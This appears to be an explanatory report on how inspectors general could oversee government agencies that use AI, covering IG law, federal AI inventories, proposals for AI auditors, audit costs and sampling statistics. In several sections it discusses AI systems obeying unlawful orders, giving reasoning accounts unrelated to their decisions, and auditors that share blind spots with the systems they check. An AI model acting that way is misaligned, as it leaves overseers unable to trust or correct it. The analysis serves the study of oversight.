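# AI auditors and inspector-general oversight of automated government agencies

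## What inspectors general do and what automation changes

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports to both its head and the legislature. The United States federal government had 70 statutory IGs in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Each leads an Office of Inspector General (OIG), staffed by auditors, inspectors and investigators. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) reports that these offices employed more than 14,000 people in fiscal year 2024, and that states and cities have more than 170 similar offices. It adds that inspectors general's work has changed little in fifty years.

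The agencies' own work is changing much faster. They have begun to give AI systems tasks such as summarising medical records and processing benefits, while some OIGs have lost staff and money since 2025. One proposed answer is to have other AI systems do some of the checking. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes agencies that use AI to process large numbers of claims and overseers who use it to examine the resulting decisions. Whether this would preserve meaningful oversight is disputed, and depends largely on how much an IG's current methods rely on having people to audit.

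### The Inspector General Act of 1978

Congress put an "Inspector General (IG) and Comptroller" in the State Department in 1959. In 1976, after its investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, it created an IG there too. The Inspector General Act of 1978 established IGs in 12 agencies. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to end the conflict of interest created by having audit staff work under the officials whose programmes they audited.

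The U.S. Code therefore describes the new offices as "independent and objective units". *Duties and responsibilities* requires them to audit and investigate the agency's programmes, recommend ways to run them better and prevent fraud, and keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. An IG with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must also tell the Attorney General.

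IGs carry out performance audits, inspections and investigations, and the Department of Veterans Affairs IG has used all three to examine how long veterans waited for care. A performance audit usually covers a whole programme and has to meet the strictest standards of evidence of the three. The IG audited waiting times at several medical facilities across a regional network. An inspection (or evaluation) tends to look at one site or one aspect of a programme, and the IG inspected access to care at a single facility. An investigation concerns what particular people did, and it can end in a prosecution or a dismissal. The IG investigated employees at one facility for allegedly manipulating waiting times to meet their targets.

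An agency head cannot forbid an inspector general (IG) to do this work, except in some cases that involve national security. IGs have direct access to the agency's records, and they can subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath, and hire their own staff. They also take complaints from agency employees, whose identities the law protects.

IGs report to both the agency head and Congress, and their reports to Congress go through the head. Twice a year the IG sends the head a report on the office's work. The head must send it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the report. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the limit is seven days. This creates tension, because the IG needs the head's cooperation to get problems fixed but may have to tell Congress things that embarrass the head. IGs can also lose their jobs. Early in his second term, President Trump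 removed 18 of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires.

IGs cannot compel agencies to act on their recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026), which puts the number of open OIG recommendations at over 12,000. An IG must post each recommendation online within three days of sending the final version to the agency head. The hope is that publicity and pressure from Congress will then lead the agency to act, and they often do.

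Like the IGs, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce, but it belongs to the legislative branch and works for Congress. It can follow public money across the whole government, whereas most IGs stay within one agency. Congress tells GAO what to examine but does not dictate its methods or findings. GAO's head serves a 15-year term, which GAO lists among the features that protect its independence. GAO also writes the standards that IGs must follow in their audits.

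### One claim in two offices

Suppose a claimant stops work because of a back injury and applies for a disability benefit. In an office staffed by people, a clerk opens a file and asks the hospital for records. Some weeks later, an examiner reads them, compares them with the rules, writes a page of reasons and denies the claim. A year later, an auditor from the OIG samples a few hundred files, including this one, and notices that the examiner overlooked a surgeon's letter. The auditor can ask the examiner why. The examiner may have been new, or a manager may have set a quota that left ten minutes for each file, in which case a colleague may already have complained to the OIG.

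In an automated office, an AI system does this work. In this report, "the agency model" means whatever system does the agency's work and is under audit. The agency model requests the records, reads them, applies the rules and drafts the denial within minutes. Either an official approves the draft along with several hundred others, or no person approves it.

The auditor's first difficulty is volume. Suppose 1,000 human examiners each closed five claims a day. Over 250 working days they would decide 1.25 million claims, and an OIG that read 500 files would see one in 2,500. If the agency's model decides ten times as many claims, the same 500 files are one in 25,000. Speed makes this worse, because a fault that appears on Monday can produce thousands of wrong denials by Friday, and an annual audit will reach them long after the claimants have run out of money.

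Automation also changes how errors are distributed. Human examiners make different mistakes, which helps auditors decide where to look. If one office denies twice as many back injury claims as the next, an auditor has a reason to visit it. A single model that misses surgeons' letters will miss them in every office, so none will stand out. But one repair to the model corrects every later claim, which retraining a thousand examiners could not do. The repair may not last, because a supplier can update the model at any time. The federal policy term for a change large enough to make earlier evaluations misleading is "significant modification". After such a change, last year's audit no longer describes the system the agency runs.

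Automation also leaves an IG with fewer people to question or hear from. Many of an IG's powers, such as taking testimony under oath, interviewing staff and receiving protected complaints, depend on people. Nobody in the automated office read the surgeon's letter and felt uneasy about the denial. Investigators can still question the officials who bought the model, configured it and approved its output, but there are fewer of these officials and they may never have seen the file. Agencies may also stop having an official approve each draft. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts.

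Automation also gives auditors records that never existed before. Human examiners left most of their thinking unrecorded, but an agency can log every document its model opened, every instruction it received, the version that was running and the text it produced. The auditor can also run the same claim again with one fact changed, which would not work with a human examiner who remembered the first attempt. It is less clear how much this helps, because the agency has to keep the logs, and a log of inputs and outputs may not explain the decision. Officials can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that when an AI system denies a benefit, its reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

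### How much AI the government reports

Civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' budgets and management. The 2025 inventory, updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses. Agencies classified 445 of them, about 12%, as "high-impact". Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) attributes 215 of those to Veterans Affairs.

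These numbers include plans, pilots and retired systems as well as working ones. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number that agencies had deployed or were piloting at 1,818. The numbers also leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies could certify certain uses on a form without describing each one, although OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) did not allow this for high-impact uses.

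The rate of growth is uncertain too. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% in a year and Brookings one of 69%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the rise reflects better reporting rather than more use. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The larger limitation for an auditor is that a list of uses does not show how many decisions each use affects. A tool that a dozen scientists try out and one that is used on every claim an agency receives could each appear as a single entry.

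OMB's memorandum M-25-21 defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as people's civil rights, health and safety, and access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, so the model in the invented back-injury claim would normally qualify. The agency would then have to test the model before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. It would also have to offer claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency must stop any use that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

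Whether a use falls into the category depends largely on the words "principal basis". According to OMB, human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the category. But *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the government's personnel office (OPM), says AI output is generally not a principal basis where an official independently reviews the data and the logic and then adopts the result. Applied to benefits, that reading would exempt a model whose drafts an official properly checks. An IG would have to find out whether the official does check them properly or just clicks through several hundred in a morning.

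Agencies judged 110 uses not to be high-impact even though they fell into a category presumed to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". At least one IG's office, the Small Business Administration's, has asked its agency to classify its high-impact uses better, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

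The safeguards for uses labeled high-impact are also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. OMB requires an independent review of each impact assessment, but the reviewer can be any agency employee who had no part in developing the system, which is a much weaker kind of independence than an IG has.

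### Five tests of meaningful oversight

An agency could satisfy every reporting rule and still escape any real check. Five tests help to tell whether oversight is meaningful, with a human auditor or an automated one:

- Coverage is the share of the agency's decisions or actions that the auditor examines at all.
- Detection concerns what happens once the auditor looks. The detection rate is the share of truly faulty decisions that the auditor flags, and it has to go together with the false alarm rate, the share of sound decisions that the auditor wrongly flags.
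- Independence is the auditor's freedom from control or influence by the audited body over its appointment, money, access, methods and reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that IG independence has no standard definition and rests on several separate provisions of the Act. For an automated auditor one would also ask who chose the system, who writes its instructions and who can switch it off.
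- Access to records means that the auditor can get at the evidence. The law gives IGs a strong right to agency records, and their authority can extend to contractors. That matters here, since contractors helped to develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave such details, by Brookings' count.
- Consequences follow when somebody acts on a finding: the claimant gets the money, the agency repairs the model, an official answers for it.

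The results of the first two tests multiply. An OIG that reads 1% of decisions and catches 90% of the faults in them finds 0.9% of all faults. An automated auditor that reads every decision and catches only 40% of the faults finds far more, which is its main attraction. But suppose that 1% of a million decisions are faulty and that the automated auditor wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones. It then produces 4,000 correct flags and 29,700 false alarms, and the high coverage has no effect unless someone has time to sort them.

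### Three jobs for an AI auditor

An AI auditor is an AI system that checks the decisions, records or behaviour of an agency model on behalf of an overseer. People use the term for at least three jobs, and evidence that a system does one well is weak evidence about the others. Suppose that in the invented case the surgeon's letter was a scanned image the agency model could not open, and the model denied the claim anyway.

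The most familiar job is checking individual decisions. The AI auditor receives the claim file, the rules and the outcome, works through the case again and flags denials that look wrong. It would catch this denial if it could read the scan. If it had the same trouble reading scans as the agency's model, it would find no medical support for the claim and pass the denial.

Reading activity records is closer to an investigation. Many newer systems are agents, which carry out a series of actions, such as searching databases, changing entries and sending letters, with little or no human direction between steps. The AI auditor searches the log of those actions for improper ones, including those that did no harm. In the example, it would find a failed attempt to open a document, followed by a decision. It would not need medical knowledge or the ability to read the letter, but it would need a complete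 and accurate log.

The remaining job is to test the model itself, which the AI auditor can do without real claimants. It writes artificial claims, submits them and compares the results. For example, it might submit a few hundred pairs of claims for the same injury, with the surgeon's letter as typed text in one and as a scan in the other. A consistent gap between the two would expose the fault before anyone lost a benefit, but only if somebody had thought to test scans. This kind of testing is possible even when a supplier withholds the model's code and data, and OMB tells agencies in that position to query the service and observe its outputs. The auditor can repeat the tests after every update. The tests will not identify people the model has already turned down, so the overseer would still have to search the files for them.

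## The arguments for and against AI auditing of government

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor, has made a detailed case for using AI to audit government. Most of the doubters are lawyers too. They disagree with him about how much an audit can achieve once AI has replaced many of the staff, but they do not want to keep AI out of government.

### Caputo's case for auditing by AI

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways because judges and legislators could not keep up with how railways set their rates. The commission's experts could, but judges and legislators had no good way to tell whether the experts were right. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs expertise for complex problems, but the more it relies on expertise, the less its overseers understand of its work.

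Courts responded by checking procedure, because a judge who cannot assess an air-pollution model can still ask whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Caputo thinks this kept government lawful but made it slow and even harder to follow. He cites a recent revision of the national air-quality standard for fine particles, in which changing one number took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. He argues that AI might change this because it could make an agency's work easier to understand as well as easier to do.

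Much of his proposal concerns the law rather than the technology. A "Model and System Dossier" would add information about the agency's AI to the record that courts review. The agency would document what the system is for, where its data came from, how often it errs and for whom, how testers made it fail, and which official is responsible for it. The agency would also have to report whether the people who review the system's output ever use their discretion. OMB already asks agencies for some of this, but a claimant could challenge a gap in the Dossier in court. In the invented back-injury case, the claimant's lawyer could ask whether the agency had ever tested its model on scanned letters.

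Models change, so Caputo adds a "material-model-change trigger". An update would count as material if it significantly altered the share of claims approved, the factors behind the decisions, the groups who gain or lose, or the basic design of the system. The agency would then have to revise the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. If the update in effect changed the rule the agency applies, the agency would have to follow the legal process for amending a rule. To meet these requirements, the agency has to know what an update did, which it can learn only by running the same test cases before and after.

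"Deference to audit" proposes how judges should use audit results. A judge would ask whether the agency had tested, documented and monitored the model to a set standard and obtained independent confirmation, rather than try to decide whether the model was right. If the agency had done this, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

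People could do all of this auditing, but Caputo more speculatively proposes giving some of it to AI systems. No agency that decides millions of claims can have people recheck them all, and most decisions get no outside review. Running another copy of an AI system costs little, so an AI auditor could in theory examine every case, pass the doubtful ones to a person and watch for drift. Caputo writes that people may have good reasons to prefer a human reviewer, but that the alternative to AI review is often no review.

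The comparison with no audit is convincing where nobody would otherwise have reviewed the decisions. An OIG that keeps reading its 500 files and adds an AI auditor loses only the money it spends. An OIG that buys the AI auditor instead of filling vacancies also loses the files, interviews and tips that new staff would have handled. A weak audit could also leave a claimant worse off in court than no audit. A court might defer to a decision that passed the audit, though it would not defer to one that nobody reviewed, and the claimant would then have to find the flaw that the auditor missed.

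Caputo partly anticipates this. He wants audits done by units inside agencies, by GAO and the IGs outside them, and by a central office for the systems with the greatest effects. He concedes that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review, and that GAO and the IGs would need more technical capacity. His strongest claims concern high-volume decisions under fairly fixed rules, such as those on benefits and permits. When a decision depends on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, he would have AI set out the options and leave the choice to people.

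He also raises the objection that a Dossier is more procedure, in an article about how procedure has clogged government. He answers in part that his plan works only if the cost of an audit grows more slowly than the complexity of the system under audit. In the past, the cost of overseeing government has grown at least as fast as the complexity of what government does. If audit costs grow in proportion to complexity, he writes, the Dossier is just another layer of sediment and the proposal fails.

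### The records that AI workers leave

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems are "in principle much more auditable than humans" because they write out their reasoning as they work and leave a trail that other AI systems can search. It proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of the government's AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security.

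Automatic flags sent straight to a congressional committee would help an IG, whose reports to Congress now go through the agency head. But Forethought notes that government contracts often require the AI supplier to retain no data, which may leave the agency under audit with the only copy of the logs.

Forethought does not expect things to go well by default. It points out that several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and it thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. An AI system loyal to whoever commands it would have obeyed those orders.

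### What an agency loses with its staff

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the worry that AI systems will carry out unlawful orders that federal employees sometimes resist. The law protects employees who refuse such orders, a later administration might prosecute those who obey, and employees have consciences. AI systems have none of these reasons to refuse unless somebody builds one in. Employees also expose abuses, as people in the system did at Abu Ghraib, whereas the government will design its AI systems to keep secrets, and officials may come to prefer them for their most controversial work.

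Automation could also make it harder for courts to stop an unlawful policy, because AI systems may finish carrying it out before a court acts. The people harmed would then have to sue the federal government, which is hard to do. They may not even know that the government is to blame, because an AI system that acts online may not reveal that it works for the government.

The loss of complaints may matter most to an IG, because complaints show the office where to look. Automatic flagging could replace some of them, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI report abuses to Congress. But flagging can't fully replace complaints, because somebody has to define what counts as suspicious, while an employee can object to an order that breaks no written agency rule. Suppose an official tells the agency's model to delay every claim from one city, and it obeys. An AI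 auditor that compares the model's conduct with its instructions will find nothing wrong. To detect the abuse, it would have to compare the conduct with the law, using a standard that the official did not write.

How much is lost when AI replaces human staff depends on how often those staff resist, and O'Keefe and colleagues give examples rather than a rate. They mostly describe what happens "by default", so different design choices could prevent some of it. Their article is a research agenda, and it leaves open whether IGs and GAO are well equipped to oversee the executive's AI and what further powers they need. If the argument is right, IGs should receive fewer complaints and open fewer cases that begin with a witness as agencies replace staff with AI.

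Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, expects AI to concentrate power in the presidency by five routes: more emergencies that justify special powers, enforcement of every law against every violator, mass persuasion, national security operations too secret and fast to oversee, and direct control of the bureaucracy. The last matters most for auditors. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. But an agency could train a model on the president's speeches and orders and use it to check every memo. This model, which Rozenshtein calls a "cognitive proxy", would supply a presidential view even on subjects the president had never considered.

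An AI auditor might rate an automated government highly even if one person had gained too much control over it, because the government's decisions would be consistent, well documented and faithful to policy. An auditor of benefit claims looks for consistency and accuracy, but checking for these would do little to detect that kind of control.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that the greater change would come from information flowing up to the president. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, expects presidents to consult a single model in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government. Most current limits on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. An IG within one agency would see little of such a model. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could make the model's funding conditional on preserving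 its prompts, outputs and logs, although the president might claim executive privilege over them.

### Approval before deployment

Because an audit may come too late, Congress could instead decide whether to allow an AI system before it is deployed. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress list certain "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI from them by default. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use AI in one of these, the president would send Congress a description of the specific system, including its test results, safeguards, authorised users and permitted modifications. Congress would negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law to allow it. Narrow systems and testing would be approved in advance. Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face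 civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe compares legislative review of a government AI system to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If one AI system can do most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head. He also thinks that legislators can judge a particular system more easily than they can write rules for every situation it might face.

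His main example is a system that combines government and commercial data, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch many criminals, but a malicious government could also use it against opponents and spare its allies, and defendants rarely prove selective prosecution. An inspector general who discovered the pattern a year later could publish it but could not undo the harm already done.

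Congress is the weak point. O'Keefe admits that it is gridlocked and unpopular, and that giving it more technical work might cripple the government's capacity to act. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, and thinks Congress should not depend on executive-branch evaluators. The office would help with expertise, but it would do less about a majority that approves whatever its own president sends or an opposition that blocks everything.

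Prior approval would not remove the need for audits either, because somebody must check that the system in use is still the one Congress approved and that officials use it only for the purposes in the law. O'Keefe expects Congress to do this through its ordinary oversight. His scheme is also largely compatible with Caputo's, because it would leave many agencies alone. The model that decides back-injury claims, for example, would probably never need a vote, and Caputo's case is strongest for systems of that kind.

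### Whether checking costs less than doing

Caputo's cost test rests on his view that "verification is generally cheaper than generation". In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict nearly the opposite. In their economic model, computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while checking depends on scarce human time. They write the human cost of checking a task as *w* × *t* ÷ *S*, where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the delay before mistakes show and *S* is the checker's experience. Experience makes a checker more efficient, but if wages rise more than in proportion to experience, the most experienced checkers still cost more per task.

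Catalini and colleagues then let AI do the checking in their model, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. Organisations choose whichever checker is cheaper, so more work appears to have been checked. If the AI checker fails on the same cases as the AI that did the work, reliability can decline while the measured figures look stable, which they call false confidence. This result follows from their assumptions rather than from data, and its importance depends on how many errors the two systems share. One of their remedies is still to use AI to extend what human checkers can do.

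The model also implies that an organisation will spend little on checking if failures cost it little. This fits public agencies well, because a wrongful denial saves the agency money until the claimant appeals, and many claimants may never appeal.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating several costs as one. Suppose an agency model goes through *V* versions in a year and decides *N* cases. The yearly cost of auditing it is roughly

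*V* × *F* + *N* × *c* + *R* × *h*

where *F* is the cost of testing one version, *c* is the computing cost of checking one case, *R* is the number of cases the auditor flags and *h* is the cost of a person's time on each flag.

The cost of Caputo's test falls mostly under *F*. A test of one version covers every case that version decides, so a $500,000 test adds only 50 cents to each of a million claims. Frequent updates reduce this advantage, because each material change requires another test. The second term grows in proportion to the number of cases, and only a lower price per check can limit it. The third is human time, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. In the earlier invented example, the AI auditor flagged 33,700 of a million claims. Sorting them at half an hour each would occupy nine or ten people for a year.

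*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a computing cost of about 60 cents a question for an AI auditor that looked for faults in the test questions used to evaluate other models. At that price, auditing a million claims would cost $600,000, although a thick medical file could cost more to read than a test question. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), two cheap models wrote a news-like article containing misinformation for about a tenth of a cent, but verifying it with a fact-checking agent cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost on average.

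The two results suggest that checking takes little work when the evidence is already at hand and much more when the checker has to find it. A claims auditor would usually have the file, but the agency model may have assembled it. If the model never requested a hospital's records, an auditor that reads only the file will see a complete-looking record and a reasonable denial. To discover the gap, the auditor would have to contact the hospital, which takes more work.

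It is also unclear whether falling prices will lower an auditor's costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year because they were bigger and reasoned at greater length. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or went up. An OIG could therefore audit an unchanging agency model for less each year, but it might save nothing if the agency kept moving to the newest model and the OIG had to keep pace.

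*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) states that the cost of evaluating agents that work through long series of steps rises "linearly or exponentially" with the length of the task. That would count against Caputo, but the paper provides no measurements to support it. None of these studies compares the cost of an audit with the complexity of the audited system, so his test remains unresolved.

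### Whether the records are faithful

Forethought's argument covers both the model's own account of its reasoning and the logs that surrounding software keeps of its actions, such as which files it opened and when. The logs deserve more trust if the model cannot edit them, because it then has much less influence over what they record. The model's account of its reasoning can be plausible but have nothing to do with its decision, and experiments can measure how often this happens.

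Engineers in other fields have faced this problem. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), researchers kept separate records of what the model proposed in each run, what the simulation tool executed and an independent recalculation of the result. They found that none of these records could replace another. Prompt instructions alone had not stopped one agent from reading stale answers, so the researchers enforced the important rules in the tool instead.

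An OIG could do much the same. In the back-injury case, the log shows that the surgeon's letter was never opened, which would contradict any statement in the denial that the agency had considered all the medical evidence. Caputo similarly recommends checking an explanation's citations against the file and testing whether the factors it names change the outcome in similar cases. He adds that people often misreport the reasons for their own decisions, so a human examiner's page of reasons is a low standard to beat.

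Action logs, however secure, can show that the model opened the surgeon's letter but not whether it gave the letter proper weight. To check that, an auditor needs either a record of reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision or experiments on the model. So Forethought's claim is much stronger for improper actions than for poor judgement.

### Whether an auditor inside the executive can stay independent

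GAO is the only outside auditor on Caputo's list that works for Congress. The IGs sit inside the agencies, and he suggests housing the central office in OMB, which answers to the president. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether any oversight body can see enough of what the executive branch does while staying independent of the president. That question became more pressing in June 2026, when the Supreme Court widened the president's removal power in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rozenshtein proposes an independent IG for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems, but warns that agencies may capture their IGs.

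*AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues that the effects of government AI depend on who uses it. It calls for independent inspectors, backed by law, to enforce ethical rules on agencies, and notes that the administration had just fired several inspectors general. On this view, a better AI auditor does little to help an inspector general whom the president can remove for using it.

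Caputo's partial reply is that outsiders can test an audit against outcomes. GAO could rerun an OIG's AI auditor on the same files, or compare its findings with the appeals that claimants later won. Nobody can rerun a human auditor's judgement this way. If an official had told the AI auditor to ignore one type of fault, a second run without that instruction might reveal it. For a rerun, the outside body would need the files, the auditor's instructions and the exact version of the model, and the executive controls access to all three.

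The choice of supplier raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that manual oversight of government AI "cannot scale", and the company is offering oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to pilot tools that examine the records behind AI-assisted decisions. It promises that oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, and that its tools will work with other companies' models where feasible. But OpenAI also sells AI to the government, so an OIG could use one OpenAI model to investigate another. An OIG that bought its auditor from a competitor would avoid that conflict of interest, but would still need to check whether the two companies' models make the same mistakes.

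## What sampling theory says about partial and complete checks

An OIG can rarely read every file, so its auditors often use a random sample to draw conclusions about the rest. An AI auditor could read every file, but it would miss some faults and raise false alarms. The mathematics used to work out how much a sample can reveal also shows what an OIG gains from a complete but unreliable check. The AI auditor can find many more faulty decisions for each hour of staff time, but people still have to read a random sample because otherwise the OIG cannot tell how many faults the AI auditor missed. The worked examples use invented claim numbers and error rates, so their results do not measure any real auditor's performance.

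### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of an agency's decisions is faulty. If an auditor picks one decision at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that two are both sound is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that *n* are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance that a sample of *n* decisions contains at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are faulty, a sample of 300 will contain at least one fault about 95% of the time. If only one decision in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of containing one, and the auditor needs about 30,000 files to reach 95%. The sample size needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the fault rate. An OIG that reads 500 files a year would need 60 years to read 30,000.

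GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide for its evaluators, calls this "discovery sampling", which auditors mostly use to guard against fraud. The auditor first sets the highest tolerable fault rate. If the sample contains no faults, the auditor concludes that the true rate is below this limit. A single fault is a reason to look further, but the guide is wrong to say it shows that the rate is at least as high as the limit. Even if only one decision in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 files will contain at least one fault 26% of the time.

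Federal auditors already use very small samples for some purposes. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which GAO publishes with the inspectors general's council, covers tests of controls, such as checking whether an authorised person approved each invoice. If 45 randomly chosen items show no deviation, the auditor can be 90% confident that the deviation rate is no more than 5%. To allow for one deviation, the auditor needs 78 items. A 5% limit would be very loose for benefit claims, since it would allow 50,000 deviations in a million claims. The manual uses 90% confidence because auditors also learn about controls in other ways, such as asking staff and watching them work, but an automated office has fewer staff to ask or watch.

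The formula does not include the total number of decisions. An OIG that reads 500 files is as likely to find a fault that affects 1% of claims when there are 12.5 million claims as when there are 1.25 million, even though coverage falls from one file in 2,500 to one in 25,000. Coverage matters more when a fault affects a fixed number of people. If 1,000 claimants are wrongly denied, 500 files have a 33% chance of including at least one of them when there are 1.25 million claims, but only a 4% chance when there are 12.5 million.

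The formula assumes that the auditor chooses files at random and recognises every fault. It still works when faults are not independent, such as when one model makes the same mistake everywhere. If the auditor recognises only 80% of faults, *p* becomes 0.8 × *p*, and the chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of files in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 91%.

### One model in place of many officials

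GAO's manual lets auditors treat several offices as one population if their controls belong to a single system. Auditors consider how uniform the controls are and whether an office can change them locally. If the offices differ too much, each one needs its own sample. Fifty offices that worked in different ways would need 50 samples of 45 files, or 2,250 files in all. If all 50 ran the same model with the same instructions, one sample of 45 might be enough.

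An auditor can therefore find a common fault in a shared model quickly. If the model mishandles one claim in 20, checking about 60 files gives a 95% chance of finding an error, wherever the files come from. Finding one is also more useful than it would be with human examiners, who may overlook a letter just because they are tired. If a model overlooks a letter, it has probably overlooked others like it, and the auditor can search for them.

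Some faults appear only under rare conditions. Suppose the agency's model cannot open hospital letters scanned in an old file format, and one claim in 10,000 includes such a letter. The model fails every one of those claimants, whereas some human examiners would have phoned the hospital. A random sample of 300 files has only a 3% chance of including such a claim. If the auditor suspects the old format and the agency can list the files that use it, reading a handful of them will expose the fault.

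Updates also increase the number of files the OIG must read, because it has to test each version separately. Suppose the agency updates its model every month and the OIG spreads 300 files evenly over the year, or 25 per version. If one update introduces a fault in 1% of files and the next removes it, the OIG has a 22% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance of finding such a fault in any given version, it would have to read 300 files a month, or 3,600 a year. GAO's manual already tells auditors who test an account part-way through the year to do more work on the remaining months. For an automated agency, it would make sense to divide the year at each update, which auditors can do only if the agency records which version decided each claim.

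### Running the model again

Paired test claims, with the letter typed in one and scanned in the other, can make up for some of this. Suppose the model overlooks a letter in the old format 30% of the time. If one claim in 10,000 contains such a letter, the error affects only three claims in 100,000, and a random sample would need about 100,000 files to have a 95% chance of including one. But nine pairs with the scan in the old format would give the auditor a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different days, the auditor should also submit some claims several times unchanged to measure this variation.

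Thinking of the right trigger to test is hard, because a claim with only 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million combinations of them, and the model might fail on just one. To estimate how many people a fault has harmed, the auditor has to go back to the files to find the share of real claims that have the trigger, then multiply it by the failure rate in the experiment.

Re-running claims also helps the auditor check updates. The auditor can put last month's claims through the old and new versions and look only at those with different outcomes. If 0.5% of a million outcomes change, the auditor has 5,000 claims to sample from, and any fault the update introduced is much more common among them than among claims in general. The comparison will not reveal a fault that both versions share.

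### A complete check of a million decisions

Suppose an AI auditor examines all 1,000,000 of an agency's decisions, of which 1,000 are faulty. Its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 2%, which many people would consider good.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

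Only 900 of the 20,880 flags, or 4.3%, are correct. Sound decisions outnumber faulty ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the sound ones produces many false flags. Statisticians call the share of decisions that are faulty the base rate. If 10% of the decisions were faulty instead of 0.1%, 83% of the same auditor's flags would be correct.

The flags are useful even though most of them are wrong. If the OIG's staff have time for 500 files, they should find about 22 faults by choosing at random from the flags, compared with 0.5 by choosing at random from all the decisions. The AI auditor makes each hour of their work 43 times as productive, and 22 claimants may get their money. But nearly 880 other claimants whose cases were correctly flagged will get nothing, because nobody will have read their flags. Reading every flag, at half an hour each, would occupy about six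 people for a year.

When faults are this rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. An auditor that caught every fault would still be right about only 4.8% of its flags. If it caught 90% of faults but had a false alarm rate of 0.2%, it would be right about 31% of its flags, or about 155 of every 500. Ranking flags by confidence would also help if the most confident flags were more often right.

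The 500 flags cannot show how well the agency is doing overall. GAO's sampling guide lists four aims for an audit sample: to represent the population, to find as many errors as possible so the agency can correct them, to include the items worth the most money, and to keep managers from knowing which items the auditor will choose, which may also discourage carelessness. According to the guide, no single sample can do best on all four. A sample of flags is very good at finding errors, but it does not represent the decisions the AI auditor passed.

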